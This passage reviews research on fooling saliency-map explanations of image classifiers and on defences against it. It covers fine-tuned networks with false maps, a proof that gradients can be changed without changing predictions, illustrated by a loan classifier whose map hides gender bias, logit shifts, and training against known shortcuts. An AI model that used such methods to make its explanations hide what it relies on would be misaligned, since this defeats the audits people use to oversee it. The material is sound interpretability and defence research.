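Piland and colleagues consider removal tests unfit for studying this kind of manipulation, because the tests measure how sensitive an explanation is to changed pixels, not how easily someone can manipulate it. That may be a good reason not to use them to rank saliency methods by robustness. But Heo and colleagues ask whether the *network* changed, and removing pixels in a fixed order is a good way to test that.

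However, the evidence covers only one network, one kind of fooling and one kind of map, and there is no such test for the ResNet50 with the 97.3% success rate. The curves are averages, which could hide changes on individual pictures. They also show only which regions the networks' predictions depend on, not how the networks use those regions. Heo and colleagues began with networks that already had a strategy and changed their weights in tiny steps, which makes the networks more likely to keep it. Their result shows that an optimiser *can* satisfy an alignment loss by changing little except the map, but not how often this happens when researchers sincerely try to align maps with human ones.

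### Other maps as a check

A regulator who suspects a false map could compute a second map with another method. In ResNet50, location fooling aimed at Grad-CAM met the success threshold on only 0.8% of the pictures for LRP, and on none for a gradient map taken at a late layer. Comparing the three maps would therefore have shown that they disagreed.

This check sometimes fails. In DenseNet121, the same manipulation also passed the threshold for the gradient map on 92.1% of the pictures, and in VGG19, centre-of-mass fooling with Grad-CAM moved the LRP map on 66.3%. Fooling aimed at LRP usually affected the other methods too. In ResNet50, location fooling with LRP also succeeded on 42.1% of the Grad-CAM maps and 81.1% of the gradient maps. Heo and colleagues attribute the spread to the methods' shared use of gradients in some form, but they could not explain why fooling aimed at LRP spreads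 more.

Disagreement between maps is therefore a useful warning, but agreement proves little. The harmonized vision transformer's maps did disagree, since its attention-based map hardly changed. However, its outputs also differed in a test with a fixed pixel order, unlike those of the fooled DenseNet121.

A more promising check is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages their input gradients. When Heo and colleagues used the plain gradient for location fooling on VGG19, top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's first five answers) fell by about 10 points before the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false. The drop in the main experiments was about 1 point.

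The toy network with the step shows why averaging helps. For the gull on the sea, where *w* is 1, the plain gradient with respect to the water is zero. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to *w* puts about 24% of the noisy copies on the slope between −½ and ½, where the derivative is 4. The average derivative for the water is then about 0.97, compared with 1 for the bird, so the water gets about half of the map. The score still has to rise by 4 between land and water, so flattening it around one kind of picture makes it steeper elsewhere. An average over a wide enough neighbourhood includes that steeper part.

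Adding noise to the weights of a fooled ResNet50 did not expose it, because its accuracy declined much like the original network's and its maps stayed false. Heo and colleagues also fooled a ResNet50 while training it to resist adversarial perturbations, and it kept that resistance. So a network that is robust to small changes in the picture can still have false maps.

### Attempts to detect or prevent false maps

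Others soon found the same problem with different methods. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) changed a network's weights and architecture so that they could produce any Grad-CAM map they wanted, with essentially the same accuracy. They also built a network whose map is correct unless the picture contains a particular pattern. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) showed that one can steer the maps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, towards chosen targets without changing its predictions.

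Defences against retrained networks are rare. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list 21 works on defence and name up to two attacks that each might address. They name the attack by Heo and colleagues for only one of these works. Most of the others concern altered inputs. For example, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, made maps more stable against tampering with the picture but did not test tampering with the weights.

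Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) provide the one exception in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*. They calculate a range that must contain the input gradient if every weight changes by at most a given percentage, and train networks to keep this range small. For many small medical images, they could guarantee that changing each weight by up to 2.5% would not produce the false map they were guarding against. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5%. There is no guarantee for larger changes, and they note that in principle some network with a corrupted gradient always exists beyond the limit. The method also protects a network only from later tampering, so a regulator can't use it to check whether the network already showed false maps.

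Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, looked for traces of the manipulation in the weights of small networks that show a false map only when the picture contains a trigger, such as a small square. Much of the manipulation depended on the learned parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales the responses within a layer. Replacing these parameters with values calculated from the test pictures reduced the distance between the networks' maps and the original maps by 91%. It is unclear whether this would work on the networks of Heo and colleagues, whose maps are false for every picture.

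Piland and colleagues changed the saliency method instead. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2 and 0. A network could therefore add the same pattern to all its scores, which would change every Grad-CAM map but no prediction. Their method applies Grad-CAM to the difference between one class's score and the average of the others, so the shared pattern cancels out. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to make their maps show a frame, then measured how much the maps from each method changed. In ResNet50, the mean squared change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the new method. The new method's maps also changed less in DenseNet121 and Inception, but not in ConvNeXt (0.111 for Grad-CAM and 0.115 for the new method). They report no attempt to fool the new method directly, so its advantage might shrink if a network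 is trained to do that.

Removal-based maps, such as occlusion maps, have a firmer guarantee. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that a limit on how much two networks' outputs differ also limits how much their maps differ. Each cell of an occlusion map is the difference between the network's output for the intact picture and its output for the picture with a region hidden. If the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.01 on any of these pictures, no cell can differ by more than 0.02.

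Two networks are guaranteed to have the same removal-based maps only if their outputs also agree on the pictures with hidden regions. Fine-tuning for accuracy keeps the outputs similar only on ordinary photographs, not necessarily on ones with a grey square covering part of the sea. A developer could train a network to recognise such altered pictures and treat them differently. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack like this on tabular data, in which a biased model gives unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that the explanation method creates. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and found a score that always ranked the correct explanation above the false ones, but again only for tabular data. For pictures, Lin and colleagues' theorem suggests filling the hidden region with realistic content, such as a plausible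 stretch of beach. Two networks that agree on all realistic pictures must then have the same removal-based maps, however different their gradients are.

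## Proofs that gradients can change while predictions stay the same

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that two networks can make the same predictions on every realistic image while their input gradients differ almost completely. Experiments by Heo and colleagues prompted the work, but the proof covers any classifier and nearly any target map. It uses the concept of the data manifold, the small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays in which real images lie. Training and test images all lie on the manifold, so they only determine how a network behaves there. A gradient also measures how the network's output responds to pixel changes that lead off the manifold, and the data don't determine that response.

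### A loan classifier with two sets of weights

Anders and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A bank scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A higher score makes a loan more likely, and a score of zero means a probability of one half. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times the income. The original classifier gives this feature a weight of zero.

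The altered classifier adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, but it changes the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The input gradient of the score is the list of weights, so gender's share of the map falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

| Applicant | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Man, income 2, tax 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
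| Woman, income 2, tax 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Man, income 0, tax 0.8 (impossible) | 0.9 | −799.1 |
| Man, income 2, tax 0 (impossible) | 1.1 | 801.1 |
| Man, income 0, tax 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Changing the applicant's gender from 1 to −1 lowers both classifiers' scores by 1.8, which cuts the probability of a loan from 75% to 33%. The two classifiers discriminate equally, but only one of their maps shows it.

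A careless removal test would endorse the false map. Setting income alone to zero lowers the original score by 0.2 and the altered score by 800.2, as if income mattered enormously to the altered classifier. But nobody pays tax of 0.8 on an income of zero. If we set income and tax to zero together, both scores fall by 0.2. (Removal tests on images can run into the same problem when they produce unnatural pictures.)

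In one sense the altered map is accurate, because the altered classifier is highly sensitive to income when tax is held fixed. The map is wrong only about applicants the bank could encounter. The definition of a decision strategy therefore has to specify a range of inputs.

The altered classifier is also more sensitive to small input errors. If a rounding error made the man's tax 0.802 instead of 0.8, his altered score would drop from 1.1 to −0.9, while his original score would not change.

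### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that each picture consists of *D* numbers and that the data manifold has *d* dimensions, meaning that there are *d* independent ways to change a real picture slightly and still have a real picture. For photographs, *d* is presumably much smaller than *D*. Take any classifier *g* with bounded derivatives and any target map *h^t*. Anders and colleagues prove that there is another classifier *g̃* that equals *g* everywhere on the manifold, and whose gradient satisfies

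$$\frac{1}{D}\,\big\|\nabla \tilde g(x) - h^t(x)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}$$

for every *x* on the manifold. The two classifiers therefore have the same training, validation and test loss.

The proof starts near a single point of the manifold. There we can choose coordinates so that the first *d* run along the manifold and the others lead off it, with value zero on the manifold itself. The new classifier is

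$$\tilde g(x) = g(x_1,\dots,x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h^t_i(x_1,\dots,x_d)\; x_i$$

The sum is zero on the manifold, so predictions there stay the same. But the slope in each direction off the manifold is now *h^t_i*, which we can choose freely. In the loan example, 0.4 × income − tax is the only coordinate that leads off the manifold, and 1000 is the chosen slope.

This formula works only near one point, so Anders and colleagues blend many local versions, using weights that add up to 1 everywhere. The blending does not change the result because all the versions agree on the manifold and the slopes of the weights add up to zero. Only the *d* slopes along the manifold cannot be changed. Each contributes a squared error of at most 1, so the average over all *D* components is at most *d*/*D*.

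The "at most 1" depends on rescaling both maps so that every value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For FashionMNIST, a set of 784-pixel greyscale images of clothes, Anders and colleagues use a 30-dimensional manifold, which makes the bound about 0.04 and allows a typical error of 0.2 on that scale. That is accurate enough to reproduce a bold shape, but it guarantees little for a map that is near zero almost everywhere.

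The bound also counts components in coordinates that follow the manifold, rather than in pixels. In pixels, the remaining error is the part of the mismatch that points along the manifold. This part is small if the mismatch points in a random direction, but it could be large for some targets. A classifier that agrees with *g* on all real pictures must have the same slopes as *g* along the manifold, because its outputs on those pictures determine them.

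### The number 42 on every picture

The theorem promises a suitable function, which need not be a network of any particular design. For curved manifolds Anders and colleagues have no formula for the altered network, so they trained one, starting from the original and minimising

$$\sum_i \big\| g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i) \big\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \big\| h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t \big\|^2$$

The first term keeps the new network's outputs close to the old ones, and the second moves its saliency maps towards the target. The target for every picture was the number 42, drawn in large digits.

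They did this with small convolutional networks for handwritten digits and clothes, and with the larger VGG16 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 42 also appeared in the saliency maps for test pictures, with a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. One altered network could produce it in the plain gradient and two other gradient-based maps. Anders and colleagues report an accuracy change of about 0.2 percent. That fits their results for digits and clothes, but their detailed CIFAR-10 results show a drop from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the type of map.

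The loss penalised changes in the outputs, not only wrong labels, so these networks stayed closer to their originals than Heo and colleagues' networks had to. The target was the same for every picture, which made it as easy as the frame in the earlier experiments. The theorem also covers targets that differ from picture to picture, such as human importance maps, but these experiments do not show how easily a network would learn to fake those.

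### Projecting the map onto the manifold

The proof suggests that we can repair false maps by keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold, since the false part points off it. For the loan classifiers, this turns both lists of weights into (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender again makes up 88% of each map. Any two classifiers that agree on the whole manifold must have identical maps after this repair.

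With pictures, it is hard to find which directions run along the manifold. For digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each picture and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for CIFAR-10, where a picture's nearest neighbours are not slight variations of it. For that dataset they trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and reconstruct it, and used the directions in which the reconstruction moves when the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They think the same step for ImageNet would take a lot of computation and be challenging.

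The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike, which confirms that the 42 lay mostly off the manifold. An opponent who knows about the projection could try to falsify the projected map instead. Anders and colleagues tried this and found the projected maps considerably harder to falsify, even when they more than doubled the weight on the target.

Projection does not stop every trick. It fails on the toy bird classifier with the hidden step if real photographs include a few marshes, so that the background can shift gradually from land to water. The direction from land to water then runs along the manifold, and projection leaves the water's false zero in place. The theorem does not cover this network because its scores for the marshes differ from the original's, but nobody will notice the difference if the test set contains no marshes.

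### Adding the same function to every class score

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes a stronger construction that does not require a manifold. The altered network gives the same probabilities for every possible image, including pure noise.

It is the general form of the shared pattern that Piland and colleagues designed their method to cancel out. If we add the same function *g* of the picture to the class score, or logit, *f_i* of every class, the probabilities stay the same:

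$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The gradient of each logit, however, changes from ∇*f_i* to ∇*f_i* + ∇*g*, where *g* can be any function. This matters in practice because, as Anders and colleagues note, researchers usually compute saliency maps from the logits, before softmax.

We can try this on the toy bird classifier by giving it two logits, *b* + 2*w* for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird". Adding 10*b* to both makes them 11*b* + 2*w* and 10*b*. The bird's share of the waterbird map rises from 33% to 85%, and the landbird map lies entirely on the bird. The probabilities don't change, so the network still misclassifies waterbirds on land as landbirds.

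Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied such a shift to a VGG19 trained on ImageNet, without further training. They summed the responses in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to all 1,000 logits. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

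A removal test that measures probabilities gives the same results for both versions, as it should, because their strategies are identical. Measuring logits instead can mislead. For the gull on the sea, hiding the bird lowers the shifted waterbird logit from 13 to 2, while hiding the water lowers it only to 11, so the bird seems to matter most. But hiding the bird lowers the probability of "waterbird" only from 95% to 88%, while hiding the water lowers it to 73%. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy.

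Computing the maps from probabilities or from the task loss protects them from the shift but not from every manipulation. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that one could add a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss. For example, a sine wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. They also note that the loss and its gradient are close to zero when a network is very confident, so small disturbances can dominate the map.

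### Which output alignment losses use

Shifting the logits can lower an alignment loss only if the loss compares gradients of logits. The neural harmonizer probably compares gradients of probabilities, in which case the shift cannot lower its loss. Fel and colleagues define the network's map as the gradient of its output *f*(*x*), without specifying whether *f* includes the softmax. But they apply the cross-entropy to the same *f*(*x*), and the code in Serre Lab's *Training*, a guide to using the harmonizer, uses the Keras library's cross-entropy with default settings, which takes probabilities as input. The guide leaves out the body of the loss function, so it doesn't confirm that the gradient comes from that same output.

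When an alignment loss does use logits, the task loss does not penalize a shift. Lerma and Lucas show that the task loss's derivative with respect to the added function is exactly zero. A standard network can also produce a shift without any new parts if the same constant is added to one feature's weight for every class, as *Beyond Softmax* (2025) explains.

The usual penalty on large weights slightly discourages a common shift, because for each feature the sum of squared weights in the last layer is smallest when the weights average zero across the classes. An alignment term would have to outweigh this effect, which may not be hard when the penalty is small.

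### What training finds

These proofs show that networks with false maps exist, but not whether an optimiser will reach one. Anders and colleagues penalised every change in the outputs, which all but forced their networks towards false maps. Someone who aligns maps in good faith imposes no such penalty, so the network's predictions can change.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, provide some evidence on what happens then. They trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the gradient for "horse" should make a picture look more like a horse. Their loss adds to the cross-entropy one minus the cosine similarity between each class's gradient and a target direction:

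$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big( 1 - \cos\big( \nabla_x f_c(x),\, t_c(x) \big) \Big)$$

The target *t_c*(*x*) points from the current picture towards class *c*. The simplest version points to an arbitrary training picture of that class, and another points to the class average. The most elaborate version takes the direction from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step.

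Ganz and colleagues trained only on unaltered pictures, and then tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% |
| Aligned, one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
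| Trained on attacked pictures | 86.8% | 60.8% |

Aligning the gradients changed how these networks behave. They resisted attacks they had not been trained on, and they lost 12 to 15 points of ordinary accuracy. A purely cosmetic change would not have affected accuracy. Putting more weight on the alignment term made the gradients more aligned and the networks more robust. One vision transformer gained ordinary accuracy with the diffusion targets, from 80.5% to 85.8%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 0.9% to 61.0%.

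False gradients could in principle make a model appear robust by misdirecting attacks that follow them. Damage that doesn't depend on gradients can test for this. Under an attack that adds random black and white pixels, the ResNet-18 with diffusion targets kept 42.6% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for the one trained on attacked pictures. Under blurring, the figures were 51.5% and 28.0%. The robustness therefore seems real.

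Ganz and colleagues' smallest experiment has almost the same geometry as the loan example. All the data lie on the line *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ in a plane, much as tax is always 0.4 times income, and clusters of two classes alternate along it. An ordinary network and an aligned one both classified every test point correctly. When an attack could move each point by up to 15, less than half the distance between neighbouring clusters, the ordinary network got every point wrong because its decision boundary ran close alongside the line. The aligned network still got 75.5% right. Here ordinary training had left the network easy to fool in directions off the manifold, and aligning the gradient made it more robust there.

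But these targets are much more detailed than a human importance map. They specify a direction of change for every pixel and every class, whereas a click map only ranks regions, usually for the correct class. Ganz and colleagues do align the gradients of logits, but their loss is harder than most to satisfy without changing predictions, because a shift common to all logits changes all ten gradients by the same amount and generally cannot match ten different targets.

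The perceptual content of the targets may also have contributed little. One arbitrary picture per class worked about as well as the average of thousands. The diffusion targets did better, so the content may matter somewhat, but much of the gain could come from gradients that vary smoothly from picture to picture.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain part of the link between gradients and robustness. They prove that a network's gradient lies mostly along the manifold if and only if small random noise affects the output much less off the manifold than overall. The share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold equals the share of the noise's effect that comes from those directions. This share is about 0.2% for the original loan classifier and more than 99.9999% for the altered one. Adding a little noise to income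 and tax separately would therefore expose the altered classifier, as the rounding error did.

A false map built from directions off the manifold thus makes the model more sensitive to noise in those directions. How much more depends on the size of the added slopes. Shifting all the logits by the same amount adds no sensitivity, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged on every input, noisy or not.

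Ordinary training does not seem to produce arbitrary maps, even though it could do so without changing the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of normal networks look meaningful, and suggest that the logits pick up some information about what pictures of each class look like. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training one network to model the pictures better and another with a penalty on large gradients. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and measured how accurately a standard network classified the remaining image. The standard network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using either specially trained network's gradients than when they were chosen using its own.

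A saliency map can do well in a removal test on a network other than the one it was made from, presumably because it shows where the object is and most networks use the object at least partly. A good score may therefore reflect general knowledge about pictures, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a network's strategy from its map.

A network with robust, meaningful gradients may still rely on shortcuts. Srinivas and colleagues divide each picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal. In their example of cats and dogs photographed in varied places, the signal is the animal. But in the Waterbirds training pictures, the water predicts the label 95% of the time, so it is also part of the signal. Ganz and colleagues did not test whether their networks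 relied on shortcuts. Dembinsky and colleagues did, and in their experiments alignment losses improved the maps more reliably than they reduced the networks' reliance on the shortcut.

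## Networks trained to ignore a known shortcut

Researchers can judge an alignment loss much more easily when they know the shortcut in advance, because they can change the shortcut at test time and see whether the network's answers change too. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) did this with handwritten digits in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They marked the pixels that a network should ignore and penalised its input gradient there during training. They then tested the network on images where those pixels no longer indicated the digit.

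### The gradient penalty and the decoy digits

Ross and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

Here *A_nd* is 1 if pixel *d* of picture *n* is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class *k*. The first term is the usual task loss, and the last is the usual penalty on large weights (weight decay). The middle term pushes the gradient towards zero on the marked pixels and does not constrain it elsewhere. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant pixels as well, because these should be small for a picture far from the decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

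They penalise the gradients of log probabilities because this worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests a likely reason. The gradient of a probability *p* contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident, so a penalty on it would be close to zero whatever a confident network relied on. For the summed log probabilities, the factor is 1 − 2*p*, which is close to −1 at that confidence. Adding the same function to all the logits also leaves log probabilities unchanged, so the shift that Srinivas and Fleuret described cannot lower this penalty.

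Ross and colleagues built their test, Decoy-MNIST, from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so every 3 has a square of shade 180 and every 7 has one of shade 80. In the test images, the shade is random.

A small network got 96% of ordinary MNIST test digits right. On Decoy-MNIST it got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. It called a 7 a 3, for example, when the square had the shade that went with 3 in training. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary MNIST. The weight decay was the same with and without the penalty, so it cannot explain the gain of about 40 points. The loss constrained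 only gradients on training pictures, where square and digit always agreed, and yet the network's answers changed on pictures where they disagreed. (Researchers have since tried the same penalty on chest X-rays, with masks from experts.)

Choosing λ₁ is hard because the validation set usually contains the same shortcut as the training set, so a network that uses the shortcut scores well on both. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the task loss are about equally large. If λ₁ is much higher, the network fails to learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than chance.

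A second method from Ross and colleagues can improve a network without human marks. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train a new network with a penalty on large gradients at those pixels. On Decoy-MNIST, one round recovered the ordinary accuracy, although some networks in later rounds relied on the squares again. The method works only when a better rule is available and a person can recognise which of the resulting networks uses it.

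Their other image experiment gives weaker evidence about how the network decides. It used tiny coloured images whose two classes could be told apart by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. When training penalised gradients at the corners, the large gradients moved to the top row. But the evidence that the network switched rules is the gradient, which the penalty directly changes. Testing the network on images that obey only one of the rules would have shown which rule it used.

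### Flat at every training picture

The toy bird classifier with the hidden step had a gradient of zero on the water and still relied on it. A smooth function can do the same. Suppose an irrelevant pixel *x* is 0 in every training picture of one class and 1 in every training picture of the other, and the network's score includes the term

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3, \qquad f'(x) = 6x(1-x)$$

| *x* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
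|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of *f* | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Slope of *f* | 0 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0 |

The slope is zero at both pixel values that occur in training, so the gradient penalty is also zero. But the network still depends on the pixel, since changing it from 0 to 1 raises the score by a full point. Training could produce such a function without anyone intending to deceive.

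Smoothness limits how much a function can change between two points where its gradient is zero. If the slope can change at a rate of at most *L*, a function that is flat at 0 and at 1 can rise by at most *L*/4 in between. The slope of *f* changes at a rate of up to 6, which is more than enough for a rise of 1. If we reduced *L* to 0.4, the rise could not exceed 0.1, and a zero gradient at the training pictures would nearly guarantee independence.

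This may help explain why the penalty did so well on the original Decoy-MNIST. Its ten shades are spaced 25 apart, so a network can distinguish them while staying flat at each one only if its output changes in steps between them. A rise of one point between neighboring shades requires the slope to change about a hundred times as fast as the same rise across the whole range from 0 to 255. For a small network with some weight decay, using the digit might be easier.

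Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* with points in a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate is relevant. A classifier that ignores the vertical coordinate has vertical decision boundaries. When they trained a small network with the gradient penalty and no weight decay, its boundary was close to vertical near each training point but curved between points, so moving a point up or down could change its class. With strong weight decay, the boundary became straight.

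Their Theorem 1 makes a similar point for Gaussian processes, a way of fitting functions in which nearby inputs are assumed to have similar outputs. A length scale determines how far this similarity reaches, and a long one produces smooth functions. Heo and colleagues fit a function of two features, with the extra requirement that its slope along the irrelevant feature *x*₂ is zero at every training point. They then derive a lower limit for the effect of changing that feature by δ:

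$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

The ratio α/β is the expected value of one over the squared length scale, and Θ means "grows in proportion to". To make the effect small, we need a small α/β, which means a long length scale and a very smooth function. The derivation uses approximations and absorbs the labels into Θ, so I read it as a statement about scaling, not an exact bound.

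In principle, one could require smoothness only along the irrelevant feature, but weight decay in a deep network smooths the response to everything, so a network that can hardly respond to the decoy may also respond too weakly to the digit.

### Training on the worst change

Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant region itself during training. Their loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

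Here α is a weight, unrelated to the α in the theorem. The mask *m* is 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the change ε affects only those pixels, and κ limits its size. The second term is the task loss after the most damaging change within that limit, and it involves no saliency map. For the function *f* above, a range of 1 around *x* = 0 includes *x* = 1, where the score is one point higher, and training penalises any mistake this causes.

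Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues approximate it. One version takes seven small steps in the direction that increases the loss, while staying within the limit. It can miss the worst case, particularly where the network is flat and the gradient is little help in choosing a direction. Another version, interval bound propagation, calculates a range certain to contain every possible output, but this range can be far too wide. If *x* varies from 0 to 1, 3*x*² lies between 0 and 3 and 2*x*³ between 0 and 2, so simple interval arithmetic puts *f* between −2 and 3, although it actually stays between 0 and 1. These errors grow with each layer, which restricts the method to small networks.

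A second theorem explains the advantage by bounding the effect of the irrelevant feature after worst-case training. The bound is proportional to the largest distance between a possible input and the nearest one covered in training. Better coverage can therefore reduce the effect without making the whole function smoother.

Heo and colleagues tested this on a harder Decoy-MNIST, because all methods had done equally well on the original. In their version, a plain coloured area that reveals the label fills half of the picture, and the digit fills the other half. The two halves swap places at random. In the test pictures, the colour always belongs to a wrong digit, so a network that used only the colour would get everything wrong. They also used three sets of real photographs:

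| Training | Decoy-MNIST, worst-group accuracy | Plant leaves, worst-group accuracy | Skin lesions, worst-group accuracy | Salient-ImageNet, relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| Worst-case changes (search) | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |

On Decoy-MNIST, each method alone misclassifies about half of the worst group, while together they nearly solve the task. The combined result depends on the settings. When Heo and colleagues reduced the permitted change from 3 to 0.1, worst-group accuracy fell to 30.0%. They also chose the settings using validation pictures with mismatched colours, which is only possible for someone who has such pictures.

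To find out why the combination works so well, Heo and colleagues measured the gradients on training pictures. The typical gradient on the coloured half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with worst-case training using interval bounds. As a fraction of the gradient on the digit, though, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with worst-case training. The penalty had evidently shrunk the gradient everywhere, including on the digit. Worst-case training had made the network much more responsive to the digit but had not fully removed its response to the colour. With both methods together, the gradient on the coloured half was small in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

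### When there are too many irrelevant pixels

Training on altered pictures has a weakness of its own, which Heo and colleagues illustrate in Proposition 1. The task is to predict a number *y* from *D* irrelevant features and one relevant feature. In the training data, each irrelevant feature equals *y* exactly, while the relevant one equals *y* plus noise with variance 1/*K*. During training we add random noise with variance 1 to every irrelevant feature, hoping that the model will stop using them. The best linear model then has the weights

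$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K+D}, \qquad w_{\text{each irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{K+D}$$

With *K* = 10 and *D* = 90, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.1, and the irrelevant features have a weight of 0.01 each and 0.9 in total. Noise makes each irrelevant feature a poor guide by itself, but averaging all 90 reduces the variance of the noise to 1/90. This is lower than the relevant feature's 1/10, so the model relies on the average.

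Strictly, the proposition applies only to random noise. A worst-case change could shift all 90 features in the same direction, and averaging would not cancel it. But in a deep network with many irrelevant pixels, a search for such a change may fail. On Decoy-MNIST, where every pixel in half of the picture reveals the label, random noise raised worst-group accuracy only to 19.5%. The gradient penalty doesn't depend on finding a damaging combination of changes, which is probably why it adds so much on this dataset.

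### Leaves, skin lesions and ImageNet photographs

The results on real photographs are less dramatic, and some of them say less about strategy than the accuracies suggest.

The plant photographs show healthy leaves and leaves with a fungal disease, and ordinary networks rely partly on the nutrient solution behind the leaf to tell them apart. Heo and colleagues replaced the background with a single average colour. This removal test uses a fixed region, so it measures behaviour. But a network trained on altered backgrounds is also more used to strange ones, so it has an advantage however much it relied on the original background.

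This experiment shows why a model shouldn't be judged by how its saliency maps look. After training with the gradient penalty, the highlighted pixels in the example pictures were all on the leaf, as one would hope. But they covered only a small part of it, and worst-group accuracy was about 10 points lower than with worst-case training. Heo and colleagues attribute this to excessive smoothing.

In the skin-lesion photographs, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the cancerous ones do. An ordinary network correctly classified 96.5% of harmless lesions with a patch and 55.9% of those without. The gradient penalty raised the second figure to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. A network that labelled more lesions harmless overall would produce the same pattern, so the gain is not good evidence that the network stopped using the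 patch. Combining the penalty with the search gave 69.6% for harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% for cancers. All of these results vary considerably between training runs.

A more direct test was to paint over the patch with the picture's average colour. Accuracy on those harmless lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. With the patch covered, accuracy was 82.5% for the network trained with both interval bounds and the gradient penalty. Even this network relied on the patch for some of its answers.

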